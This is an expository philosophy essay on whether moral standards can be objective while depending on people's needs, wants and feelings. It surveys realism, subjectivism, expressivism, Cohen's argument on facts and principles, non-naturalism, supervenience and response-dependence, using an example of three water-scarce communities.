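# Whether moral standards can be objective while depending on social needs, wants and feelings

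## What "objective" and "dependent" mean

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, what would make them true and how anyone could find out. Ordinary ethics covers questions such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, while metaethics covers what sort of thing the wrongness would be and whether there is any.

One of the oldest disputes in the field is whether people make moral standards or discover them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* illustrates it with Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon proposes that justice is a human arrangement adopted for the sake of peace, and Socrates holds that it is an independent and eternal standard for judging such arrangements. Glaucon's proposal makes justice something like law or politeness, which explains why people who have to live together would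 care about it. But conventions differ from place to place, and it is hard to see why anyone should respect a convention unless it is fair or useful. Judging conventions this way seems to require a standard that is not itself a convention.

To many people, the wrongness of slavery does not seem to be a matter of taste or local custom. Yet it also seems that nothing would be right or wrong in a world where no creature could suffer, want or need anything. Beauty raises the same difficulty, since a person can apparently have bad taste, yet it is odd to suppose that a sunset would be beautiful if nobody could ever enjoy one. Can a standard be objective and still depend on what people feel, want and need? The answer depends a good deal on what "objective" and "depend" mean, and philosophers use both words in several ways.

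### Three communities

Travellers pass through three imaginary communities. The people of River have plenty of water and no duty to give it to travellers, who can drink from the bank. Desert A has little water, and its people approve of giving some of it to travellers. Desert B has just as little, but its people approve of refusing it to travellers. Desert A differs from River in its circumstances and from Desert B only in its attitudes.

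If there is a duty to give water in Desert A but not at River, the desert traveller's need can explain the difference without any appeal to feelings. But if the people of Desert A have a duty to share and the people of Desert B do not, the difference in attitudes must explain this, because the two deserts are otherwise the same by stipulation.

### A diamond, and the main positions

Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, uses two facts about a diamond to explain how attitudes can make a difference of this kind. The diamond is carbon, and it is worth $1000. If everybody believed it was something other than carbon, they would all be wrong, but if everybody thought it was worth $500, it would be worth $500. The price is still a fact that people can know and that a single buyer can get wrong. But unlike the diamond's composition, it depends on what people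 think, and Joyce calls facts like this non-objective.

On the traditional definition, moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth is attitude-independent (or "stance-independent"). This means that, like the facts of chemistry, they would be true whatever anyone, actual or hypothetical, believed or felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), in its revision of July 2026, defines realism by only two claims, that moral statements purport to report facts and that some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought as a further condition that some accounts add. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2025), in *Beyond minimalism*, argues that this further condition is necessary. Some relativists accept that there are moral truths but think that the same claim can be true as one person assesses it and false as another does, and the two-part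 definition leaves it unclear whether they are realists.

Realists also disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Naturalists hold that moral facts are of a kind the sciences can study. Someone who identifies moral obligation with producing happiness is a naturalist, since the sciences can study happiness. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts exist but are not of that kind. G. E. Moore gave the classic argument for non-naturalism in 1903. He argued that for any natural property, such as being pleasant, one can still sensibly ask whether a thing with that property is good, whereas nobody who understands the word "triangle" wonders whether triangles have three sides. The *Moral Realism* entry sets out the naturalists' reply that one can also sensibly wonder whether water is H2O, even though it is.

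Subjectivism is the view that someone's attitudes make moral claims true. In its simple form, these are the speaker's actual attitudes, so "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". Joyce remarks that no professional philosopher endorses a view this crude, but it is a useful baseline. It is also a naturalist view, because approval is an ordinary psychological fact, so a naturalist need not be a realist. Relativism is the view that a moral claim is true only relative to a person or group. Constructivism is the view that moral truths are what follows from agents' practical standpoint, roughly their values taken together, or from a procedure they are committed to. In the best-known procedure, John Rawls's, imaginary people negotiate principles for distributing goods without knowing what place in society they will have.

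Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe anything. In A. J. Ayer's early version, from 1936, "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone of voice. This is easy to confuse with simple subjectivism, which holds that speakers report their disapproval, so their claims can be false. Ayer thought that speakers express disapproval without reporting it, so their claims are neither true nor false.

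Finally, error theorists, most famously J. L. Mackie, think that moral claims do aim at truth but are never true. They view wrongness as an atheist views God, believing that people who talk about it mean what they appear to mean but that no such thing exists.

### Why "mind-independent" is too coarse

The usual shorthand for objectivity, "mind-independence", is nearly useless here if taken literally, because it would rule out almost every realist theory of morality. Cruelty is wrong at least partly because it hurts, and pain is mental. Whether a death was a murder depends on an intention. Joyce finds mental ingredients in one moral theory after another. Utilitarians ground obligation in happiness, Kant in what a person can consistently will, and Rawls in an imagined decision. Richard Boyd, a naturalist who calls himself a realist, identifies goodness with a cluster of properties that help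 to satisfy human needs, and most human needs have something to do with minds.

The shorthand also fails in the other direction. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, takes a judgment to be subjective when its truth depends on a point of view, and gives the example of two people facing each other across a dinner table. For one of them the salt is to the right of the pepper, and for the other it is to the left. The judgment depends on a point of view, but that point of view is just where the person is sitting and involves nothing mental.

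The shorthand also fails for psychology. Dunaway points out in *Realism and Objectivity* that nothing depends on itself, so every theory of the mind automatically treats mental facts as independent of mental facts. This is true even of behaviourism, the view that pain is just dispositions to scream, grimace and so on, which philosophers ordinarily class as anti-realist about pain.

A standard can also depend on people because they invented it. Dasgupta's example is the off-side rule in football. Roughly, a striker is off-side if she is closer to the opponents' goal than the second-last opponent when a team-mate plays the pass. Whether she was off-side depends on where the players stood, so even a referee with strong opinions can get it wrong. But people made the rule up. In 1866 it referred to the third-last opponent, and the present version is better only in that people prefer the game it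 produces. Dasgupta concludes that the truth of a judgment can be independent of anyone's point of view even though the choice of concepts in it is not. A duty to travellers might be similar. It could be exact and public, and a person could break it without noticing, even if desert people devised it because it suits desert life. Glaucon could accept all of this, but Socrates would want to know whether anything made the duty the right rule apart from its suiting the people who devised it.

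A narrower notion than mind-independence defines "objective" better. In *Defending Moral Mind-Independence*, Warenski treats it as a central feature of ordinary moral thought that judging something wrong does not make it wrong. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* gives a stricter version, on which a fact is stance-independent, roughly, if one can give a full metaphysical account of it without mentioning any attitude, actual or counterfactual. Warenski's condition is easy to meet, since even a subjectivist who ties wrongness to what people would feel if they knew all the facts can agree that nobody's actual judgment makes an act wrong. Cuneo's condition excludes this kind of subjectivism because it also covers the attitudes people would have.

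### Three ways to depend on Mary

"Depends on" needs as much care as "mind". Joyce offers three formulas, each of which ties goodness to the approval of a person called Mary:

- x is good if and only if Mary approves of x.
- x is good if and only if Mary would approve of x (in such-and-such circumstances).
- x is good if and only if x merits Mary's approval.

The people of Desert B can take Mary's place, with x as the refusal of water to travellers. If actual approval determines what is good, refusing is good simply because they approve of it.

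With "would approve", it depends on the circumstances in the brackets. They might or might not feel differently if they had watched a traveller die of thirst. A property is response-dependent if a thing has it because certain subjects would respond to that thing in a certain way under certain conditions. Colour is the usual example, on the theory that being red is a matter of looking red to typical human beings in suitable conditions. Philosophers speak of idealisation when the conditions improve on people as they are by giving them full information, coherence or impartiality.

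If the formula uses "merits", Desert B's approval does not settle whether refusing travellers is good, since people can approve of things that do not merit it. This formula is hard to classify. If refusing travellers merits approval because it is good, its goodness does not depend on approval, and a realist can accept the formula. If being good is nothing more than meriting approval, human responses are part of the idea of goodness, though they still cannot make something good. Joyce adds that "if and only if" can be read in several ways: the link might be necessary or might merely happen to hold, and it might follow from the meanings of the words or have to be discovered by investigation. Two people who both say that goodness depends on approval may therefore agree on very little.

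### Tropman's definition

In 2018 Elizabeth Tropman proposed a definition of moral objectivity meant to cope with all this, and Joyce's entry reports it. Take the fact that some act x has a moral property M, such as being wrong. That fact is objective if and only if it does not depend only on

(i) any actual or hypothetical agent's belief, or noncognitive attitude, about x's being M, or
(ii) any actual or hypothetical agent's noncognitive attitude about x.

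A noncognitive attitude is one like approval or desire, which is not a belief and so is not true or false.

Utilitarianism is a fair test of Tropman's definition, because it makes obligations depend on mental states and yet most people would call it objective. Suppose that digging a new well is obligatory because it would produce more happiness than anything else the community could do. Happiness is a mental state, but whether digging is obligatory also depends on how much happiness the alternatives would produce. Nobody's state of mind settles it alone, so the obligation is objective on Tropman's definition, which seems right. The definition also rightly counts simple subjectivism as not objective, since on that view an act's wrongness depends only on the speaker's disapproval.

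The word "only" may make this definition too permissive. Suppose a theory says that an act is wrong when it harms someone and the speaker disapproves of it. Wrongness would then depend partly, but not only, on disapproval, so the definition would count it as objective. It should not, because the speaker could make a harmful act permissible just by ceasing to disapprove of it. Removing "only" creates a different problem. Part of the happiness a feast produces is people's enjoyment of it, which is a noncognitive attitude about it, so utilitarian verdicts about feasts would no longer be objective. It is better to ask whether the principle is objective, rather than each verdict. Enjoyment affects what the utilitarian principle requires on a given day, but utilitarians who are realists think the principle itself would hold whatever anyone felt about it.

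### Objective is not the same as absolute

Joyce argues that the common reading of "objective" as "the same for everybody" confuses two distinctions. The first, between objectivism and non-objectivism, is about whether moral facts depend on attitudes. The second, between absolutism and relativism, is about whether the truth of moral claims is relative to a person or group. The distinctions are independent, so all four combinations are possible.

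| | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Everyone ought to produce as much happiness as possible, whatever anyone feels about that principle. | Each caste has its own duties, and that is simply how the universe is. |
| **Non-objective** | An act is wrong, for everyone, if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. | An act is wrong relative to a speaker if that speaker disapproves of it. |

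In Joyce's caste example, someone who believes in caste duties is a relativist because they think the same act is right for one group and wrong for another, but they need not think that anybody's attitudes made it so. The ideal observer comes from Roderick Firth, who in 1952 equated moral properties with dispositions to draw certain responses from a being who is omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate. His theory is absolutist because it sets one standard for everybody, and it is non-objective by Tropman's test because that standard consists in a reaction. Firth himself called it objectivist because it depends only on how such an observer would respond, and no such observer has to exist. So even people who hold these theories disagree about which row of the table the theories belong in.

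Bringing in attitudes does not always remove disagreement. It does in the case of the salt and pepper, where both diners can be right, but Dasgupta points out that it need not on an expressivist view. Suppose that to judge charity good is to adopt a plan that anyone in certain situations, oneself or another, should promote it. Someone with that plan and someone with a contrary one cannot say that each is right from their own standpoint, because the plans cannot both be carried out. If the people of Desert A want everyone with a well to share it, and the people of Desert B want everyone with a well to keep outsiders away, their conflict consists in that difference in attitudes.

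### Two things worth calling objectivity

Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, thinks that non-realists can also legitimately use the word "objective". Realists use it to mean attitude-independent, and their model is astronomy. The Earth goes round the sun whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. Hopster's alternative is standpoint-invariance. A person's evaluative standpoint is the full set of their value judgments, and a moral claim is standpoint-invariant if it follows from every standpoint in a range of different ones.

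Suppose that the values of Desert A and Desert B, thought through consistently and with all the facts in view, both required giving water to a traveller in danger of death. The duty would then hold in both places, and the people of Desert B would be mistaken about what their own values required. The duty would still depend on what people value. Objectivity as standpoint-invariance comes in degrees, since the range of standpoints can be two neighbouring villages, all human beings, or every creature capable of valuing anything. Attitude-independence has no obvious degrees of this kind. But an attitude-independent duty, unlike a standpoint-invariant one, could hold even if it followed from nobody's values. Whether it would have the authority to give reasons to a person who did not care about it is a separate problem.

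### Rosen's doubt

In 1994, Gideon Rosen granted that people have intuitions about when to call something objective, but argued that every attempt to find the principle behind those intuitions fails. He concluded that "there is ultimately nothing in the neighborhood to discuss."

Dunaway sets out one of his main arguments. Suppose that a law is constitutional if and only if the Supreme Court would judge it so after investigation. Constitutionality is then response-dependent, which makes it as good a candidate for non-objectivity as any. But how the judges would rule is a plain fact about how certain animals respond to a problem, just as it is a plain fact that a mouse would run from a cat. If a law's being constitutional just is the fact about the judges, then it is as objective as the fact about the mouse. The same argument applies to anything response-dependent, so everything is objective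 and the word "objective" no longer distinguishes some things from others.

Dunaway asks what would have to be true for the argument to work. Write O(p) for "it is objective that p" and RD(p) for "p is response-dependent". Rosen needs the following premise, which, in a general form that covers any proposed mark of non-objectivity, Dunaway calls Collapse:

O(RD(p)) → O(p)

Collapse is the principle that if it is objective that p is response-dependent, then p is itself objective. A useful notion of objectivity must apply to some subjects and not others, so Collapse must be false for any such notion.

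Dunaway offers an example that has to do with knowledge. Call a subject non-objective if forming a belief about it competently, without faulty reasoning, is enough for knowing. Jokes may be like this: if a person competently finds a joke funny, there is no further fact to miss. The furniture of the Oval Office is not, since one can reason without fault about a chair there and still fail to know. Now take a setting in which competent believers know only the non-objective facts. There "objective" and "not known" go together, and with K(p) for "p is known" Collapse turns into

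¬K(K(p)) → ¬K(p)

which means that people who do not know that they know something do not know it. Dunaway thinks this plainly false. A person can know that she is cold without knowing that she knows it. So Collapse fails for this notion, and Rosen's argument cannot get going against it. Rosen had aimed only at metaphysical notions of objectivity, as Dunaway acknowledges, but Dunaway's preferred account of realism, which ranks subjects by how fundamental they are, escapes too. Facts about what is fundamental could be very fundamental themselves without everything else being so.

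Attitude-independence also seems to escape. What buyers think determines a diamond's price, but it doesn't make it true that prices depend on what buyers think. So the price is not objective even though its dependence on buyers is, which Collapse rules out. Rosen could fairly reply that this distinction hasn't been shown to matter, because nobody has shown that the diamond's price is any less real than its carbon. That may be right, but we can ask whether the duty in Desert B would change if its people felt differently without claiming that the duty is less real. Dasgupta, who has his own doubts about objectivity, also thinks that Rosen "goes too far", because even if human beings are simply part of nature, the line between thinkers and the rest of the world could still be one of nature's real divisions.

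The choice of notion affects whether morality can be both objective and dependent. Dunaway points out that on the knowledge-based notion, a morality that depends on minds can be fully objective. Suppose I ought to give you ice cream if you want it, and you have lied to me about wanting it. I reason without error but reach a false conclusion about my duty. My duty depended on your state of mind, yet I could be wrong about that duty just as I could be wrong about a chair.

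## Fixed principles applied to different circumstances

The simplest way for a duty to be objective and still vary from place to place is for one principle to hold everywhere while the facts it applies to differ. Take this rescue principle:

> Anyone who can save a person from death at small cost ought to do so.

At River, nobody needs the locals' help to stay alive, so the principle does not require them to hand out water. In Desert A, a traveller without water will die, and the community loses little by giving one person a drink, so its people have a duty to do so. If the well ran so low that a villager would die if a stranger were given a drink, the loss would no longer be small and the duty would no longer apply.

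The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls this parametric universalism. A parameter is a value one has to fill in before a formula gives a result. If P is the principle and c the circumstances, the duty is P(c). The duty differs between River and Desert A because c differs, while P stays the same.

c can include feelings and wants as well as needs. Suppose that travellers in one region feel insulted if their host offers water before asking their name, and that travellers in another region feel insulted if the host asks first. A single principle against insulting guests then requires opposite manners in the two regions, and only people's feelings explain the difference. Shelly Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, argues that this kind of variation should not trouble anyone who believes in universal principles. His example is a promise, which gives the person who made it an obligation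 that other people lack. According to Kagan, relativists believe that the fundamental principles themselves vary.

Parametric universalism is also weaker than some other views called universalism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998) describes a view in which principles hold for everybody and prescribe the same things to everybody, as when people say that all human beings have the same rights. The rescue principle holds for everybody, but it requires more of people who live beside the only well.

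However, attitudes can still determine what is right under a fixed principle. The principle that everyone ought to do whatever their community approves of also holds everywhere and takes circumstances as inputs, but it requires the people of Desert A to share their water and the people of Desert B to withhold theirs. To rule this out, a universalist needs some account of which principles are fundamental and what makes them true.

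### Cohen's argument

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to show that fundamental principles never rest on facts. He set out the argument in "Facts and Principles" (2003) and again in a later book, *Rescuing Justice and Equality*. His main opponent was John Rawls, who held that even the first principles of justice respond to facts about the human condition. Jon Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, reconstructs the argument from the book. By a principle Cohen means a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do, and by a fact he means any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. The argument has three premises:

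1. Whenever a fact F supports a principle P, there is an explanation of why F supports P.
2. That explanation involves a more ultimate principle, which a person could go on holding even if they came to deny F.
3. The series of ever more ultimate principles does not go on for ever.

It follows that every principle that rests on a fact also rests on some principle that does not.

The water case illustrates the steps. Let P be the principle that the people of Desert A ought to give water to travellers, and let F be the fact that travellers there die without it. F supports P because of the rescue principle. Someone who discovered that travellers always carried plenty of water would give up P, but would have no reason to give up the rescue principle. The rescue principle may itself rest on a fact, such as that death deprives people of a life they value. If so, a more general principle, about not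 letting people lose what they value, explains why that fact matters. Cohen thinks this has to stop somewhere. He finds it implausible that anyone's convictions contain an infinite series of principles, and he adds that a person who needed one would lack a clear grasp of what they believed and why. He challenges anyone who doubts the second premise to produce a fact that supports a principle without the help of a further principle.

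The conclusion allows principles to mention facts. Thomas Pogge distinguishes principles that refer to facts in their content from principles that apply only if certain facts hold, and he thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles of the first kind. The rescue principle mentions death and cost, but it doesn't presuppose that anyone is dying.

Cohen's conclusion may be too easy to reach. If F supports P, anybody can write down the conditional "if F, then P", which holds whether or not F is true. An example is "If travellers will die without water, give them water". Cohen can reply that he asked for an explanation, and such a conditional only repeats that the fact supports the principle. But this reply assumes that a better explanation always exists. If some chains end in a bare conditional, Cohen's conclusion is still true of them, but much less interesting.

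Cohen's view may also lead to a regress. Lea Ypi, in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, compares it with Plato's theory of forms, which faces an old objection that each explanation requires another of the same sort. If F supports P only with the help of the rescue principle, perhaps F and the rescue principle together support P only with the help of something else. But Cohen seems to have an answer to this version of the objection, because the duty in Desert A follows logically from the rescue principle and the relevant facts, without any further moral principle.

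Mandle's own objection concerns how people justify moral beliefs. He favours reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. On this method, principles and judgments support each other, and people are surest of their judgments about creatures like themselves in familiar conditions. Cohen admits that it is bewildering to ask which principles would suit adults like us who lived for only twenty-four hours. If so, it seems perverse to look for the foundations of justice in principles that have to cover such creatures.

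Thomas Hurka, replying to Mandle, argues that this confuses what explains a truth with what gives people reason to believe it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people learned about gravity by watching things fall. Likewise, our judgment about a dying traveller can be evidence for the rescue principle even though the principle explains why the judgment is true. Mandle was not fully persuaded, because he did not see how explaining why a principle is true could differ from giving reasons to believe it.

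Hurka's distinction answers the objection as Mandle first put it, but it is most natural for someone who already thinks that moral principles exist to be discovered. People who think, with Rawls, that we construct principles may doubt that there is anything left to explain once we have justified them, and Cohen's argument does not refute them. Cohen is officially neutral about what kind of thing an ultimate principle is, and he even allows that such principles may not be objects of belief, which would suit an expressivist. Chris Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, came to think that the argument threatens naturalism only if one adds further commitments. The argument also does not exclude the principle of doing whatever one's community approves of, since that could be somebody's ultimate principle and rest on no further fact.

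### Non-naturalism

Suppose that the rescue principle is ultimate. If we ask what makes it true, non-naturalists answer that nothing outside morality does.

G. E. Moore thought goodness was a property in its own right, which could not be reduced to anything else. His open question argument led him to reject defining "good" as "pleasant". Michael Ridge points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* that Moore equally rejected defining it as "commanded by God", even for a God outside nature. Moore could still accept that all pleasant things are good, and even that they must be, as long as he denied that being good and being pleasant are the same property.

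For a time Moore also held that right acts are, by definition, the ones with the best outcomes. On this view, circumstances in the desert case determine what giving or refusing water would lead to, and the further property of goodness determines which outcome is better.

Moore had more trouble explaining what "non-natural" means. In 1903 he proposed that natural properties can exist by themselves in time. C. D. Broad objected that the roundness and brownness of a penny cannot do this, although both are clearly natural, and Moore eventually gave up the proposal. The common definition of natural properties as those the sciences can study avoids Broad's objection, but Ridge complains that it doesn't explain what makes a property fit for scientific study.

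In his 2003 defence of moral realism, Russ Shafer-Landau tries to bring moral properties closer to the natural world by distinguishing a property from its instances. Wrongness in general is not a natural property, since lies, thefts and refusals of water share no natural feature that could be wrongness. But each instance of wrongness consists entirely of natural facts. When someone in Desert B sends a traveller away to die, the wrongness of that act consists of facts such as the traveller's thirst, the water in the well and the refuser's knowledge of both.

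David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) defends "robust realism", the view that there are normative truths (truths about what people ought to do or have reason to do) that do not depend on anyone's responses, cannot be reduced to natural truths, and are there to be discovered. Enoch's main argument starts from deliberation. A person who agonises over whether to give away water is trying to get the answer right, not just picking an option, and this seems to presuppose that there is an answer. Enoch argues that because people cannot stop deliberating, they are entitled to believe in the normative truths that deliberation requires. He compares this to physicists believing in electrons because their explanations require electrons.

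The obvious objection is that needing to believe something does not make it true. Enoch replies that one could object to belief in electrons in the same way, since a theory that would explain a lot may still be false. The comparison has some force, but it depends on whether deliberation needs robust truths. A person in the desert might deliberate by asking what she cares about most, and someone who thinks deliberation never involves more than this will not think she needs robust truths.

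Another objection comes from Max Hayward, in response to Richard Yetter Chappell. As Ridge reports, Chappell holds that a virtuous person acts on ordinary facts, such as that an act would spare someone distress, and that non-natural properties only mark those facts as the right ones to act on. Hayward responds that our commitment to the value of, say, a partner should not depend on whether non-natural properties exist. It would be odd for the people of Desert A to stop giving water because they had become convinced that there were no such properties.

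Derek Parfit and Scanlon defend a less metaphysical non-naturalism in which reasons are basic. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit credits Scanlon with showing that the most fundamental normative truths concern reasons rather than right and wrong. Parfit also holds that normative truths can be as true as any others without implying that reality contains a special extra part. He compares them with mathematics, where people can know that there are primes above 100 without first settling whether numbers exist somewhere.

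Scanlon's basic notion is a relation, which Metapsychology's *Being Realistic about Reasons* writes as R(p, x, c, a). It holds when a fact p is a reason for a person x in circumstances c to do a. In the desert example, p is that the traveller will die without water, x is a villager, c includes the state of the well, and a is giving the water. Whether p is true and whether the circumstances are c are ordinary empirical questions. Scanlon also believes in pure normative principles, which specify what would be a reason for whom if certain things were true. These principles do not depend on which of those things are actually true, so they can play the role of Cohen's ultimate principles.

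In *Normative realism and ontology* (2017), Scanlon calls his account of what exists "domain-based". Mathematics, natural science and thought about reasons are different domains, and each has its own standards for answering its questions. A claim that meets the standards of its domain needs no support from other domains, as long as it doesn't conflict with what they establish. Claims about witches fail because they imply things about causes that science rejects, whereas claims about reasons have no such implications.

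Scanlon's account of domains may count too many claims as true. Suppose the elders of Desert B speak of "well-reasons", and that a stranger's thirst counts as a well-reason for refusing to share. Their standards may be consistent and conflict with no scientific findings. If that is enough for truth, there are truths about well-reasons as well as about reasons, and it is unclear why anyone should follow one set rather than the other. Scanlon can answer that "why should anyone?" is itself a request for reasons. But the elders could ask for well-reasons instead, and his account does not seem to show that they would be asking the wrong question.

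### Supervenience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says non-naturalism must explain how we learn about moral properties and how those properties fit in with natural ones. The first task raises the question of how creatures shaped by evolution could have come to know moral facts. The second involves answering both J. L. Mackie's charge that moral properties would be too strange to believe in and a more exact problem, which philosophers call supervenience.

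Moral facts supervene on natural facts if there can be no moral difference without a natural difference. Write N(w) for all the natural facts in a possible world w, including facts about minds, and M(w) for all the moral facts. Then for any two possible worlds w and v,

if N(w) = N(v), then M(w) = M(v).

Nearly everybody accepts supervenience, the view that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. As Ridge observes, denying it allows a world in which Hitler killed the same people with the same intentions and did nothing wrong. The reverse does not hold, because people in two deserts could have the same duties even if the sand were a different colour in each.

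This is awkward for a non-naturalist. If wrongness is something over and above the thirst, the refusal and the death, the non-naturalist has to explain why it can't be present in one case and missing from another that is otherwise the same. Väyrynen (2016) stresses that supervenience requires an explanation because it is a necessary connection, and that a theory without a good explanation is in that respect worse than its rivals.

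Fixed principles supply part of the explanation. If the moral facts result from applying a principle P to the natural facts, then M(w) = P(N(w)), so the same natural facts always give the same moral facts. Enoch makes a similar point with an analogy to law: two people in exactly the same situation under the same tax code owe the same tax. But tax codes differ between countries, and if P likewise differed between possible worlds, two worlds could share all their natural facts and still differ morally. So the non-naturalist has to add that the ultimate principles could not have been different, and it is hard to explain why. Scanlon holds that his pure principles are necessary, but that necessity still needs explaining.

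Shafer-Landau's account faces the same difficulty. Ridge argues that even if natural facts make up each instance of wrongness, it does not follow that exactly similar facts must always do so. A lump of clay can make up a statue, yet a lump of the same shape that formed by accident may not be a statue. The account also needs the premise that whatever natural facts make up an instance of wrongness do so necessarily, and Ridge asks why we should accept it.

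Other theories seem better able to explain why two acts with the same natural features cannot differ morally. A naturalist thinks that moral properties are natural properties, so acts that share all their natural properties must share their moral ones. An expressivist can say that people make moral judgements in order to recommend acts on the basis of their natural features, and that recommending one of two identical acts while condemning the other would defeat this purpose. An error theorist thinks that nothing has moral properties, so no two acts ever differ in them.

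Ridge thinks the naturalist's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because it seems at least as obvious that moral facts supervene on non-moral ones, and identifying moral properties with natural ones does not explain that. Non-naturalists can also point out that whether something is a chair supervenes on its microphysics, though nobody expects to define chairs in microphysical terms. Even so, McPherson's *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience* concludes that non-naturalists have few attractive replies. Failing to explain supervenience is a real problem for non-naturalism, but whether it is decisive depends on how bad it is to leave a necessity unexplained, and the alternatives have problems too.

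### The verdict on Desert B

The answer to what the people of Desert B ought to do has to come from the content of the principle, because supervenience does not settle it. Supervenience rules out a moral difference between the two deserts only if there is no natural difference between them, and Desert B's approval of refusing travellers is itself a natural difference.

If the rescue principle is true, the people of Desert B have the same duty as the people of Desert A and are mistaken in approving of refusal. The traveller's need and the burden of giving a drink are the same in both places, and the principle has no exception for people who disapprove of helping.

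The villagers' feelings can still count as facts about the case. If giving water to strangers distresses them, that distress counts against helping. It would be a poor reason to let somebody die, but it might be a good reason to have travellers camp a little way from the village. On the non-naturalist view, however, the villagers' feelings cannot make the rescue principle true or false. If everyone in both deserts came to approve of letting strangers die, there would be new facts about distress and resentment to consider, but the same principle would determine how much they matter.

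## Moral truth fixed by human feelings

According to simple subjectivism, "refusing travellers water is wrong" means "I disapprove of refusing travellers water". Suppose a woman from Desert A says that refusing is wrong and a man from Desert B says that it isn't. They seem to contradict each other, but if simple subjectivism is true, she has said that she disapproves and he has said that he doesn't, and both are right. Their remarks are as compatible as one person saying "I'm hungry" and another saying "I'm not".

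A simple subjectivist can point out that the two still want different things, since she wants travellers to get water and he would rather they didn't. That is a real conflict, and expressivists think moral disagreement consists in conflicts like it. But simple subjectivists treat the two remarks as reports of the speakers' feelings, and both reports can be true.

Simple subjectivism also makes it too hard to be wrong. Unless the man from Desert B misreads his own feelings, perhaps by mistaking embarrassment for disapproval, whatever he sincerely says about right and wrong is true. If he approves of refusing this year and disapproves of it next year, he can't look back and decide that he used to be mistaken, because he will have spoken truly both times.

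### The response-dependence schema

A theory can avoid both problems and still tie morality to feelings if it stops treating the speaker's present feelings as the standard. Antti Kauppinen sets out the general form of such theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*. Slightly reworded, it is:

> x is M if and only if subjects S would have response R to x in conditions C.

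M is a moral property, such as being wrong. S is whoever's responses count, which might be one community, all human beings or some improved version of them. R is their response, such as disapproval, anger or a desire. C is the condition they must be in, such as being calm and knowing what happened. The link has to hold necessarily, not just in the world as it happens to be. Most ways of filling in the letters are absurd. Kauppinen's example is a theory on which wrong acts are those that would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker early in the morning.

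Suppose S is human beings in general, R is disapproval, and C is being calm and knowing the facts. The woman from Desert A and the man from Desert B are now making claims about the same people's responses, so they cannot both be right. Either could also be mistaken. The man might approve of refusing only because he is angry with a particular traveller, or because he wrongly believes there is another well an hour away. If S is instead the speaker and C is whatever state the speaker is in, we get simple subjectivism.

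C must not be defined as "whatever it takes to get it right". Kauppinen uses the example of a circle to explain why. A shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circularity would believe it to be circular in perfect conditions for detecting it. This is necessarily true, but it doesn't show that circularity depends on anyone's beliefs, because describing the detectors and conditions as perfect already presupposes facts about which shapes are circular. Similarly, if C were "conditions in which people notice what is wrong", the schema would be true even if wrongness had nothing to do with feelings. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, gives a less obvious case. If a theory explains being funny by what amuses people in normal conditions, and counts having a sense of the comic among those conditions, the explanation presupposes what it was meant to explain.

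Philosophers also disagree about whether R should be a feeling at all. Crispin Wright prefers a judgment, arguing that a person who lacks the concept of being funny cannot really be amused. David Lewis objected that if valuing something were only having a belief about it, the idea of valuing would not explain why valuing is a favourable attitude.

### Colour and cruelty

The model for these theories has usually been colour. John Locke distinguished primary qualities such as shape, which we can conceive of without thinking of our responses, from secondary qualities, which are powers to produce sensations in us. Francis Hutcheson put moral approval in the same category as colours and tastes. David Hume compared virtue and vice to sounds and colours, which he said were "not qualities in objects, but perceptions in the mind."

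Hume's remark suggests that a tomato has no colour when nobody is looking at it. For Locke, colour is a power in the object to produce a sensation, so a tomato in a dark cupboard still has the power to look red. Hume sometimes wrote this way too, describing virtue as a power of producing love or pride.

On Locke's view, people can be wrong about colours. A red car may look brown under an orange street lamp, and someone who concludes that it is brown is mistaken. Jaffro contrasts the claim that "blue" applies to things that look blue with the claim that it applies to things that look blue in normal conditions. On the stricter claim, something is blue if and only if it looks blue to people in normal conditions, so people in other conditions can be wrong about whether it is blue.

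Much of this applies to cruelty. A man who tortures a dog in a locked shed is cruel even if nobody ever finds out, since people who saw him would be appalled. And spectators who enjoy a public flogging may miss its cruelty because they are drunk or excited. So a theory modelled on colour allows for wrongs that nobody witnesses and for crowds that are mistaken.

John McDowell compared moral qualities to colours to defend a kind of moral realism against Mackie's error theory. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), he agreed with Mackie that moral experience seems to make us aware of features of the world, but argued that Mackie misunderstood what people must believe if they trust that experience. Cuneo (2001) explains in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?* that, on McDowell's proposal, moral qualities need not be "brutely there", unrelated to human sensibility, but could be dispositions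 to produce certain responses in us. Locke thought colours were dispositions of this kind, and few people conclude from his view that nothing is red.

The comparison between values and colours has limits. In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Millgram points out in verse that anyone with a brush can turn a red thing green. If values were like colours, it seems we could paint over them too, but it is hard to see what painting over an act's cruelty would be. This may not be a serious problem, because paint gives an object a new surface, and the nearest equivalent for an act would be to do something else instead. Gagging the victim so that onlookers hear no screams doesn't change the act's cruelty, just as putting tinted glass in front of a car doesn't change the car's colour.

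A more important difference is that people have reasons for their moral responses, whereas nobody weighs reasons to see that a tomato is red. Jaffro imagines a man who hates his neighbour's garden gnomes and wonders whether to say so. He might keep quiet because the neighbour has a right to decorate his own garden, because the remark would hurt him, or because it would make it harder to live next door to each other. He has to weigh these considerations, and he could weigh them badly.

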